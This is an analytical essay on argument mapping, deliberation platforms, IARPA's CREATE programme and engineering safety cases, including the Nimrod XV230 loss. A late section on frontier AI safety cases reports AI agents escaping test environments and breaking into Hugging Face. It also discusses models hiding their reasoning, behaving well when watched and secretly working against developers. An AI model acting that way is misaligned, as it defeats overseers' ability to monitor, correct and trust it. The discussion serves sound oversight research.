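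This may not matter to a website's owner, since the discussion is more pleasant either way, but it matters if the people who go quiet have something useful to say. A man who is furious about vaccines may also be the only participant who knows about a real fault in the official figures. A study could separate the two explanations by having the same people use both tools in turn, or by reporting how many people in each half never posted.

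Klein reports a probability of less than 1.5 in 10 billion that chance would produce such a gap. The test treats all 1,727 posts as independent, but his own explanation for the gap is that one toxic post provokes the next. If he is right, a single early quarrel could have raised the scores of many forum posts, and the evidence is weaker than it appears from the test.

The scoring program also makes mistakes, as Klein acknowledges. In his examples, a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert" scores only 4 out of 100, while a sympathetic message to someone who has been called a big fat jerk scores 76. Such errors may not cancel out between the two halves, because the map asks for short, single points and for questions, and a bare question may score low whatever its author's mood. A fairer comparison would leave out the questions and compare only the arguments on the map with those on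 the forum.

Toxicity was low in both halves, and Klein wants to repeat the study with communities that are more toxic to begin with. It would be best for independent researchers to do this, since Klein has a stake in a company that is commercialising an earlier version of the software. The participants were commenting on newspaper articles and had no decision to make, so the experiment could measure civility but not whether their judgements were correct.

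### CREATE and the intelligence analysts

Some of the conclusions that intelligence analysts reach turn out to be true or false. In 2017 the intelligence research agency IARPA started a programme called Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation, or CREATE. Its parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), said the programme would develop and test ways for large groups to reason together. ODNI hoped that analysts would better understand which evidence and assumptions supported their conclusions and which conflicted with them, and that their analyses would become more accurate.

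IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* lists four main contractors, all universities, and each built its own system. The government technology news outlet GCN (2017) described three of them at the planning stage. The University of Melbourne's SWARM was to be an online platform where a group assembles its arguments as in a wiki. Its algorithms would summarise each participant's reasoning strengths and biases, and use the summaries to improve the group's output. Syracuse University's TRACE would divide the work among a crowd and reduce individual errors. Co-Arg came from George Mason University, which had a $7.4 million contract. George Mason University (2017) describes Co-Arg's two parts as Cogent, an automated assistant for analysing evidence, and Argupedia.

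Monash University's BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) combines the Delphi method with Bayesian networks. In the Delphi method, people give their estimates separately, see what the others said and then revise. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts in which each link carries probabilities, so new evidence about one fact changes the probability of the others. This makes BARD closer to a calculation than the other systems. The council would have to supply the chance that a faulty instrument reports cracks, but BARD could then work out how much the second instrument's reading should raise confidence in the first.

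Volunteers from the public tried out the systems. Science Near Me's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation*, a recruitment notice, asked people who liked explaining and debating their reasoning to give two or three hours a week. In one evaluation, the testers posted a series of problems, and for each one the volunteers chose among the four systems above and two others, Concur and Conclude. Each research team made a short video to attract volunteers. The target team size for SWARM was 24, while BARD and Concur used teams of 12 and Co-Arg used teams of up to 12. TRACE and Conclude users worked alone, although the original plan for TRACE included communication among teams.

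This arrangement makes it hard to tell what a tool's structure contributes. Volunteers who pick a system that requires probabilities probably like probabilities, and would perhaps have reasoned well without it. Team sizes also differ. At two or three hours each, 24 volunteers put in 48 to 72 hours a week on one problem, while a person working alone puts in two or three. If a SWARM report were better than a TRACE report, the extra labour would be the first explanation to consider. BARD and Concur allow the cleanest comparison, since both used teams of 12, but only if the same sort of people chose them. The Italian researchers avoided that problem by assigning people to tools at random.

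Reports are also hard to score. Graders might check whether analysts state their assumptions, consider other explanations and say how sure they are. A tool that prompts its users for each of these will help them score well, even if they answer without much thought. Graders disagree with one another too, and Wachsmuth and colleagues found that even trained annotators did.

Problems whose answers are known, or soon will be, avoid both difficulties. Researchers can give a group the evidence from a settled case, with names and places changed, and count how often it reaches the right conclusion. They can also ask questions about the near future and check the answers later. Among the studies of student discussion, the only ones that came close to this were the two experiments in Wecker and Fischer's meta-analysis that judged whether students' statements were plausible and correct.

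CREATE ended early. *Solving problems with Co-Arg* (Verbiest, 2018), an article in George Mason's student newspaper, says the programme was planned to run for four and a half years from January 2017, until mid-2021. According to IARPA, it ended in February 2020. IARPA's summary of the finished programme says that the tools help analysts assess evidence, identify gaps and challenge assumptions, but cites no scores for reasoning or accuracy.

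The summary instead describes a practical use of SWARM. In the spring of 2020, about 100 researchers from Australia's eight leading universities used it for three weeks to work out what might happen if the government relaxed its COVID-19 restrictions in different ways. At the end of April they delivered their report, "Roadmap to Recovery", to the health minister and the chief medical officer. This is good evidence that busy experts were willing to use the platform and could finish a difficult document on it quickly. We don't know what 100 experts would have written in the same time with email and a shared document. The report compared several policies, but Australia could follow only one, so later events could test at most the analysis of that policy.

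## Do mandatory argument diagrams catch errors in safety cases?

Volunteers in the CREATE evaluations chose whether to take part and which reasoning tool to use. In parts of aviation, defence, rail and nuclear power, a developer must supply a safety case before a system goes into service. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer then has to read it, so if errors still get through, the reason can't be a shortage of users.

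Britain first required safety cases in 1984, in regulations on major industrial hazards, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Such rules generally require an argument but don't specify its format, though engineers often draw it as a diagram. The record of safety cases is therefore good evidence about compulsory structured argument, but weaker evidence about diagrams.

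### Two notations for one argument

Suppose the town in the bridge example can't afford a replacement this year and wants to keep running buses over the cracked bridge. Its engineer could write the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Read from the top down, the diagram might contain:

- **Goal 1:** The bridge is acceptably safe for buses until the town replaces it.
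- **Strategy:** Show that each known hazard is under control.
- **Assumption:** The list of hazards is complete.
- **Goal 2:** The cracks won't reach a dangerous length before the next inspection. **Evidence:** a calculation of how fast they grow.
- **Goal 3:** No vehicle above the weight limit can cross. **Evidence:** a test of the barrier.

Goals go in rectangles, the strategy in a parallelogram, the assumption in an oval and the evidence in circles. Goal 1 links down to the strategy, which links down to Goals 2 and 3. If the engineer hasn't yet tested the barrier, a small diamond goes under Goal 3 to mark it as unfinished.

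The other main notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from Adelard, a London safety consultancy. CAE calls goals "claims" and puts an "argument" node between a claim and its subclaims to explain why the subclaims are enough. For a bridge, this node would state that the bridge is safe enough if every hazard on a complete list is under control. GSN's strategy describes how the engineer divided up the problem, whereas CAE's argument node is closer to Toulmin's warrant, and a reviewer can dispute it.

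Either diagram makes it easy to check that every branch ends in evidence. But the engineer hasn't considered that floods could wash out the bridge's foundations, so the diagram looks finished even though it doesn't mention floods. The only sign of the problem is the oval about the list, which a reviewer may overlook because nearly every safety case needs a similar assumption.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

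On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the safety consultancy Risktec's summary of the official inquiry, traces the danger to design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989.

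The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The inquiry found that the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000 (quoted in London Review of Books, *Normalisation of deviance*). Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). He also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident (reprinted in Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

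*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a judge's talk to a conference of nuclear engineers, explains what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. About 40% of the risks in the case had not been dealt with properly, including the fatal one. The case listed that risk, so this failure differs from one in which nobody foresaw the hazard. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the risk should have appeared above a diamond, the symbol for an undeveloped part of the argument. The people responsible nevertheless accepted the case as complete during a PowerPoint session.

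The inquiry's main explanation was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Someone who already believes the conclusion will treat an open item as paperwork. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have seen the open items differently, because they knew about the ageing aircraft's maintenance problems. But they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them had heard of it.

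None of the four faults that Haddon-Cave identifies in the Nimrod safety case concerns notation, but he does warn about GSN in general. Because a GSN diagram starts from the goal that the system is safe, he argues, its makers can collect support for a conclusion they have already chosen. He had also seen GSN charts that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave false comfort. He cites Tim Kelly, a York researcher closely associated with GSN, who lists an "illusion of pictures" among seven traps for safety cases, in which elaborate coloured charts make both their makers and their readers overconfident. Kelly also describes diagrams in which one box claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to a separate hazard log, where the situation is less clear-cut.

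Reviewers had failed in similar ways before. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London heard that auditors of rail safety cases concentrated on paper trails. A former inspector of railways told Cullen that people seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same problem in military audits, which tended to examine how a team had produced a safety case and not the argument in it. An auditor could therefore correctly report that every required document existed without checking whether the aircraft was at risk of fire.

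Still, accident inquiries are a skewed sample, because nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case leads an engineer to reroute a fuel pipe and this prevents a fire. The Nimrod case shows that a compulsory argument with an independent adviser can miss an obvious and fatal risk, but not how often this happens.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, which he called "invaluable". He wanted the services to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would start from what might go wrong. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had similarly suggested that the top claim should be that the risks are controlled, and that the case should point out where they aren't yet. According to a December 2009 statement by Haddon-Cave, the government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations,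 including a new approach to safety cases.

### Faulty reasoning in finished safety cases

Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found a significant number of logical fallacies, many of the same few types. In a 2006 paper with the same title, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues argued that removing fallacies is essential for a safety case to reduce the risk of an accident.

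Their categories include using the wrong reasons, drawing the wrong conclusion and omitting key evidence. The bridge engineer could argue that the bridge is safe because no bus has ever fallen through it, which is the reasoning that misled people about the Nimrod. She could conclude from the barrier test that the bridge will never carry too much weight, although the barrier wouldn't stop three legal buses from queuing on it at once. Or she could leave out a recent inspection that found the cracks growing faster than before. A careful reader could catch the first two mistakes from the diagram alone, but would have to know about the missing inspection from somewhere else.

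Three safety cases are a small sample. Identifying a fallacy takes judgement, so other readers might have counted differently. A system can also be safe even if its safety case contains a fallacy. But engineers wrote these industrial documents for a serious purpose, so the requirement to lay out an argument evidently didn't remove basic errors.

One obstacle is the cost of good reviewers. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues note that people review safety arguments by hand, which takes expensive expertise. They would like software to find some of the fallacies. Software should find errors of form most easily, such as a claim that appears among its own supports. A missing inspection would be much harder to detect, for the same reason that a human reader would miss it.

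Neither Nimrod nor the work on fallacies isolates the effect of the diagram. Isolating it would require showing flawed arguments to some people as maps and to others as prose, which the studies of mapping courses also didn't do. For safety cases, the test would need to score flaws visible in the argument separately from omissions. Diagrams would probably help reviewers notice a goal that lacks evidence, since the gap is visible on the page. But they could cause reviewers to miss more omissions, if Kelly is right that an impressive chart makes reviewers overconfident. *Safety Cases*, a review of research in the field, discusses more broadly how to appraise the evidence on safety cases.

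### Can a number say how much to trust the argument?

After reading a long safety case, a reviewer still has to decide whether the argument is strong enough, and some researchers want to calculate its strength. An assessor scores how much confidence each piece of evidence or low-level claim deserves, and a formula uses those scores to calculate confidence up the diagram to the top goal.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure of Goal 2, of Goal 3 and of the assumption that the hazard list is complete, and Goal 1 needs all three. If the three are independent, confidence in Goal 1 is

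0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

If three claims are each 90% likely to be true but aren't independent, the probability that all three are true can be anywhere from 0.7, when the possible errors never coincide, to 0.9, when they always do. That range may be tolerable. With 20 claims at 95% each, the probability is 0.36 if the claims are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 0.95 if they aren't.

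Other formulas have worse problems. Suppose a formula averages the confidence in each subgoal, and a case has ten subgoals. If nine are certainly true and the tenth, that the cracks won't bring the bridge down this year, is certainly false, the formula gives the case a confidence of 0.9.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods. They reproduced the example safety cases and calculations that the methods' inventors had published, and showed that the methods could also give implausible results. They knew of little evidence that working safety engineers would get trustworthy results from any of them. Inventors usually hadn't run a controlled experiment or checked their method against past systems, and had only presented one example in which the resulting number looked reasonable.

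An example like that is weak evidence because its author already has an opinion about the safety case and can check the number against it. A reviewer needs the number most when nobody has a settled opinion. Some later methods drop the assumption of independence and work with ranges like the ones above, and their inventors argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect them. This is an improvement, but the inputs are still somebody's judgement, and there is no obvious way to measure the probability that a list of hazards is complete. Many of the people involved at the start of the Nimrod project would probably have rated it very high.

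### Searching for defeaters

Defenders of safety cases can accept most of this criticism but blame collecting support for a conclusion without looking equally hard for reasons to reject it. Kelly similarly writes that a safety case needs one person skilled at developing it and another skilled at challenging it, and that the challenger's skills are too often missing.

Assurance 2.0, a recent framework for safety cases, records challenges in the diagram. A reviewer who is uneasy about a box attaches a doubt to it, which can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone must later either dismiss each doubt as unwarranted or sharpen it into a defeater, a specific claim that counts against the box, such as "the calculation of crack growth assumes last year's buses, and the new ones are heavier". The investigation of the defeater becomes a small argument that stays attached to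 the diagram. If the bus company's order shows that the new buses are heavier, the engineer has to redo the calculation. If it shows they weigh the same, the defeater fails, but later readers can still see it and why it failed.

The aim of Assurance 2.0 is a justification that no remaining defeater would overturn. This is close to Dung's idea that an argument stands if its defenders can answer every attack, except that Assurance 2.0 also requires people to look for the attacks. They ask what could still be wrong and whether anyone has looked, rather than how confident they are as a number. This is more useful to a reviewer because she can use the answer to decide what to do next.

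This method would have suited the Nimrod safety case. The aircraft had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s. If invited to contribute, an engineer at Kinloss could have taken a minute to add the doubt that fuel leaked in a bay with a hot pipe. But if the manufacturer's staff had supplied the doubts while believing the aircraft was safe, they could have raised many minor ones, answered them all, and made the same mistaken argument more convincing. The method gives a team no way to know when it has thought of enough doubts, a problem it shares with Wigmore's charts.

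Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be succinct and light on documents, because people don't read long ones. A diagram that keeps every doubt and its investigation is also in tension with this advice, because it will grow, and it may grow fastest for the systems people understand least.

### Safety cases for training AI systems

AI companies have begun to borrow the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offered safety cases as one way to do it. Researchers have since published templates based on different kinds of evidence. Some are for arguing that a model isn't capable of serious harm, others that safeguards would stop it, and one relies on AI debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*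 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which revisits the foundations of the method, notes that the discussion is still young. Habli had earlier written with Kelly that graphical arguments can create "an illusion of truth".

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes. OpenAI had recently paused such training after its agents broke out of their test environments. The documentation would "ideally" rise to the level of a safety case, but OpenAI does not require this and calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level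 of capability. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review that OpenAI's September guidelines call for. After the team behind a training run writes its safety case, a member of another team looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check whether the argument's content is valid. OpenAI should also have a plan ready for pausing all the affected training at once if somebody later finds a flaw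 that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole.

As written, several of these rules address Haddon-Cave's complaints. The dissent gives somebody the job of finding fault, the auditors are supposed to examine substance as well as process, and the plan for pausing keeps the document in use after its approval. The weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model, whereas a regulator who refuses to license a reactor doesn't report to the company building it. Executives can say no, and OpenAI has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did badly in safety tests. But David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches before he resigned, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it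 does pause training when it needs to slow down. If Robinson is right, OpenAI's reviewers work under a pressure that the Nimrod's reviewers didn't have, in addition to the usual temptation to believe their own colleagues.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the guidelines but thinks that following all of them still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries in particular about "the enumeration pattern", which relies on the same assumption as the bridge engineer's list of hazards. The engineer can at least draw her list from a long history of collapsed bridges. Someone training a model with new abilities has a much shorter history to draw on, and the model, unlike a crack in a bridge, might look for gaps in the list.

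### Who outside the company would read them?

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards, and Goodfire would study the models' internal workings. OpenAI described the assessments as "complementing our safety cases". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce would see safety-case documentation during a six-week study of how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. Transluce couldn't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures.

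Apollo's project comes closest to reviewing an argument. Six people would work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers, using these claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

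The support for claims 2 and 3 depends on claim 4, but a GSN diagram would show all four as goals side by side under one strategy, where they would look independent. The evidence for claims 2 and 3 is largely that nobody has seen subversion. This evidence is much weaker if claim 4 is false, because a model that hides its reasoning could pass the tests and behave well whenever it expects somebody to look. Multiplying four confidence numbers as if the claims were independent would ignore this. A reviewer should start with claim 4, but she can't see that from the tree unless its author has drawn the dependence.

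Apollo plans to publish two reports that state its methods and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These protections are useful, but Apollo's access is limited. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's announcement.

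The most worrying term is that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview. The people who could have pointed out the Nimrod's fire risk were outside the process, and Apollo may likewise never meet an engineer who knows, for example, that the monitoring fails on long tasks. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

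Assessors also have limited time. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. The safety case for a large training run might refer to about as many records, and an assessor with six weeks would have to choose which boxes in the diagram to check.

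## Why did most argument-mapping and debate platforms stall?

Nobody has to use a debate website, whereas a regulator can refuse to license a reactor if its operator hasn't produced a safety case. Designers of public platforms had to persuade people to join, and few platforms attracted many users. Some closed, while others stayed online for years with a small following or found a narrower use than their founders had planned.

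### What became of the platforms

King (2018), in *Deliberation and Decision Making Online*, a PhD thesis at the University of Westminster, studied a dozen platforms and interviewed people who had built or run them. Eight of the platforms stood as follows in 2017 and 2018:

| Platform | What people do on it | Position in 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthmapping | Map premises, critiques and rebuttals in public | Online for over ten years, with 89 maps in its largest category |
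| DebateGraph | Build linked maps of issues, positions and arguments | Online; its site listed CNN and the White House among its users |
| Rationale | Draw argument maps for study | In courses, notably in Amsterdam and Australia |
| bCisive | Draw decision maps for organisations | Available, but less popular than Rationale |
| Parmenides | Answer structured questions about a policy | Four public debates; demand mainly from the legal field and private organisations |
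| ConsiderIt | List pros and cons and mark how far they agree | Original election guide inactive; software still in use elsewhere |
| Rbutr | Link web pages to pages that rebut them | A peak of 20,000 users and very little money |
| Pol.is | Vote on short statements, without replying | Part of government consultations in Taiwan |

The full record is probably worse than King's sample suggests, because he picked platforms that showed signs of substantial use, which excludes projects that failed early. He also cites Mark Klein, the designer of the Deliberatorium, who listed such tools and noted that many were no longer active and that others showed no evidence of large-scale use.

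People who build these tools acknowledge the general problem. De Liddo and Strube (2021) called a conference paper *Understanding Failures and Potentials of Argumentation Tools for Public Deliberation*. Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023) write in *BCause* that mapping tools "have so far struggled to spread", which they blame mainly on poor usability and a lack of room for ordinary storytelling. De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026) compare seven prominent platforms in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, and only two of them, Kialo and their own BCause, use argument maps.

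Most organisers of public deliberation use general software instead. Meylan-Stevenson, Hawes and Ryan (2024), in *Democracy Online*, interviewed officials, consultants and non-profit leaders who run such events. Zoom was the most common tool, and they often chose it because participants already knew how to use it.

### The labour of making a map

Turning ordinary talk or prose into a structured map can take a great deal of labour. The Society Library, a non-profit that maps public debates, charted by hand the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Jamie Joyce, who runs the organisation, reports in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that her team extracted 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 sources in roughly 8,000 hours. That is about 82 minutes an item, or four years of full-time work for one person. The team stopped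 when the grant ran out, with the map still unfinished.

According to a note at the end of Joyce's post, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote it for fun in the style of the blogger she was answering, so the phrasing may not be hers. The figures are the organisation's own count.

Drawing boxes and arrows probably took only part of the 8,000 hours. The researchers had to find and read seismic hearings, economic assessments and activists' videos, and a thorough prose report would have needed much of the same reading. The Italian experiment with the Deliberatorium gives a better idea of how much work the structure itself adds. Moderators there spent about 32 minutes on each idea, in addition to the time participants spent writing their posts.

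On a public platform, the contributors do much of this work. Somebody who wants to say that the bridge inspector is incompetent must first decide whether this is a new claim or an objection to an existing one, then find the right box to put it under. De Liddo (2022), in the lecture slides *New Technologies for Public Deliberation*, calls this barrier the "cognitive leap". Travis Kriplean, who developed ConsiderIt, told King that "whenever you add structure, you add barriers". He found the scheme of issues, positions and arguments hard to learn and settled for lists of pros and cons, though Klein thinks the scheme is simple enough.

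Even small barriers can put people off. An interviewee from a local council told Meylan-Stevenson and colleagues that when the council posted a survey link on Facebook, people often left their views in the comments instead of opening the survey. Filling in a survey takes much less effort than using an argument map.

Anastasiou and De Liddo designed BCause to make structured discussion easier to take part in, and tested it on 216 paid crowd workers in groups of 18. Some groups used a plain chat window with "like" and "thank you" buttons. Others sorted their posts into positions, pros and cons. Some of these groups could also mark how far they agreed with a position and rate how trustworthy it was, and some could reply directly to each other as well. They report that discussions with the structure and the richer feedback were more cohesive and less polarised. De Liddo had already concluded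 from her group's laboratory experiments that structure doesn't reduce engagement, and that BCause needs no training.

These results are good evidence that people can use a well-designed structured tool, but they provide little evidence about whether people would choose to. The workers earned $10 an hour and had to contribute at least twice, so even bored participants had a reason to stay that visitors to a public website lack. Each discussion began with only six posts, so nobody had to search a map of thousands of items for the right place. Members of the same group ran into difficulties when they tried BCause in two real communities. In their paper on those trials, *A Tale of Struggles*, Anastasiou, De Moor and colleagues (2023) argue that a tool can be usable for individuals without being useful to a community.

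Bad software also accounts for some failures. *Debate tools*, a post from about 2010 on the web forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to map the case for cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. The writer gave up on Argunet after finding no way to move a box once it was on the screen. bCisive worked better, but it did nothing with the structure once the writer had entered it, and the writer judged it little more than a fancy mind-mapping tool. Having to label each statement as a reason, an objection or a piece of evidence had helped, but a plain table would have done that as well.

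The work of turning arguments into maps is a good explanation of why large maps remain unfinished, but a weaker one of why so few people visited the maps that others had already built, since visitors don't have to do that work.

### Waiting for an opponent

The LessWrong user also stopped because the map needed other people's objections, and there seemed little point in continuing without them. Scott Alexander, the blogger Joyce was answering, argues in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* that this is a general problem. Alexander compares debate sites to dating sites, since both are useless until they have so many members that anyone who joins can find a suitable partner in a reasonable time. Debate sites have more trouble attracting those members, in Alexander's view, because logical accuracy appeals to people less than sex does.

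Truthmapping's numbers fit this account. Its founder, Jack Paulus, found that about 90% of its roughly 1,000 users only read, which leaves about 100 who wrote anything. The three largest categories (philosophy, politics and social issues) held 221 maps in total. If both counts describe the same period, the site had fewer than one active writer for every two maps. Anyone who posted an argument depended on those 100 or so people to notice it and respond.

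The comparison with dating is inexact because two people can contribute to an argument map at different times. An objection added a year late still goes in the right place and helps later readers just as much. But whoever made the original argument has probably stopped checking the map by then.

Rbutr avoided the problem by using arguments that people had already published elsewhere. When a user opened a web page, a browser add-on showed links to pages that rebutted it. Nobody had to wait for an opponent, and the founder, Shane Greenup, reported no spam and no inappropriate rebuttals. The project reached 20,000 users but still struggled, and Greenup told King that its biggest limitation was the lack of money or any way to earn it. So recruitment can't be the whole explanation, although 20,000 users is a small number for a tool that anyone with a browser could use.

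### What people get from arguing

Forums give the latest post the most attention, which rewards repetition. Paulus called this the soapbox problem and built Truthmapping to fix it. Truthmapping allows only one rebuttal to each critique, so anyone who thinks of a better answer has to edit the old one. The site archives earlier versions.

This helps readers, but writers lose the pleasure of winning by having the last word or by making someone else's point more wittily. Alexander doubts that people want to argue in the first place. He thinks they want to embarrass an enemy with a link, and an argument starts only if somebody objects. He admits that he likes writing that his opinion is right and that he answers critics out of obligation. A tool that makes answering them slower and more exact offers him nothing, because he thinks a formal map is an inefficient way to convince anyone.

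The Italian experiment seems to count against this, since structure didn't reduce how many people stayed, but its participants already had a reason to take part.

Competitive policy debate in American universities is a more interesting counterexample. A former debater, commenting under *Debate tools*, describes a note-taking method called "flowing". Each speech gets a narrow column on a sheet of paper, and each reply goes in the next column, level with the argument it answers, so a gap in a row shows an unanswered point. The result is effectively an argument map. Debaters drew it at high speed with a four-colour pen and a legal pad, and more recently they have used spreadsheets.

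The commenter says that debating took 20 to 60 hours a week. Students put up with that much structured argument because a judge scored the round, and by custom an unanswered argument counted as conceded. This rule rewarded students for answering each other's arguments, which is what the builders of mapping sites hope users will do. But it also rewarded speaking very fast and making more arguments than the other side could answer. Graded rules for argumentation frameworks have a similar weakness.

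### Somebody who has to act on the result

The judge gives debaters a reason to keep their notes in order, but most public platforms had nobody in that role. Klein told King that, in his experience, the most important incentive for taking part is that the discussion is connected to a real decision.

Rationale and bCisive offer something close to a natural experiment because, according to King, they have identical code and different labels for the boxes. The company behind them marketed Rationale to teachers and bCisive to organisations making decisions, and Rationale did better. Usability can't explain much of the difference, since the software is the same. Timo ter Berg, who worked on Rationale, suggested that mapping slows a decision down. If so, a teacher can still require students to do it, while a private organisation is likely to drop it. Schools may also have had more reason to buy,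 because the published evidence of benefit concerned students. However, use in schools is limited by a shortage of instructors who can teach mapping well.

A platform can be useful to decision-makers without argument structure, as Pol.is is. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements but can't reply to them, and the software groups people by how they vote. Colin Megill, one of its developers, argues that large discussions stop making sense as soon as people respond to particular messages, because a reader then has to follow each exchange to understand any part of the discussion.

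vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process, used Pol.is as the first of four stages, before public meetings with officials and experts. The government committed to either turn each point of consensus into law or explain why it couldn't. Supporters say the process settled a dispute over online alcohol sales in a few months after years of deadlock. By its own count, vTaiwan had handled 26 cases by February 2018, and 80% of them had led to decisive government action. However, ministers may have sent it the questions they were ready to act on.

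Pol.is takes little effort to use and was used by a government that listened, so its success can't show which of the two mattered more. It may also have suited officials because it gave them a list of statements that most people accept, which a minister can put into a bill. An argument map full of unanswered objections would mostly have given them more work.

DebateGraph also had important users, and its maps could hold charts, videos and links as well as arguments. One policymaker who used it to study obesity valued it more for collecting and presenting different kinds of data clearly than for supporting debate. When researchers tried it with experts on European legislation, three found it rather easy to use and two found it rather difficult.

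Users of Climate CoLab, an MIT project, discussed climate policy under headings much like those of the Deliberatorium. King reports that Climate CoLab had over 85,000 participants. It also ran contests in which expert judges chose the best proposals, with a $10,000 prize for the overall winner. The structure evidently didn't keep people away, though many presumably came for the contests and never opened a debate.

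Organisers of public deliberation describe similar needs. De Liddo and colleagues held five workshops with 35 people from campaign groups and other civic organisations, and found four recurring difficulties:

- hearing from people who rarely take part
- reaching a shared understanding
- explaining the process clearly enough for policymakers to trust its results
- fitting in with existing tools and institutions

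Argument maps most directly address the second of these four problems. A platform that solves it but neglects the others still leaves an organiser with a document that no institution knows how to use.

These problems partly explain the platforms' shortage of money. Greenup and Paulus couldn't work full-time on their projects, so the software improved slowly. Eric Gordon, who developed a role-playing game for public meetings, told King that funders had come to prefer extending existing tools over paying for new ones, and increasingly wanted measurements. He admitted that designers, himself included, had concentrated on building things and had not planned evaluations that could justify a grant. A site with few users has trouble showing that it works, which makes it harder to raise the money to find more users.

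### Do real disputes fit on a map?

Alexander thinks such projects would fail even with money and users. He says he has seen about a dozen fail and always turns down their grant applications. His main objection is that real arguments seldom have the form a map requires. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone accepts it, concluding that a lockdown was a bad idea still requires knowing how large the damage was, what other harms and benefits there were, and how to compare them. Someone may also oppose lockdowns on civil rights grounds, regardless of how the harms and benefits compare. Two circles and an arrow leave out nearly all of this, and he thinks adding more circles soon becomes a struggle against the method.

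He also denies that disputes usually come from factual errors or named fallacies. He was on a panel about why people disagree over the risks of AI. The best explanation the panel found was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument that AI could improve explosively, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly, as they usually have. Neither group had made an error that an argument map could show.

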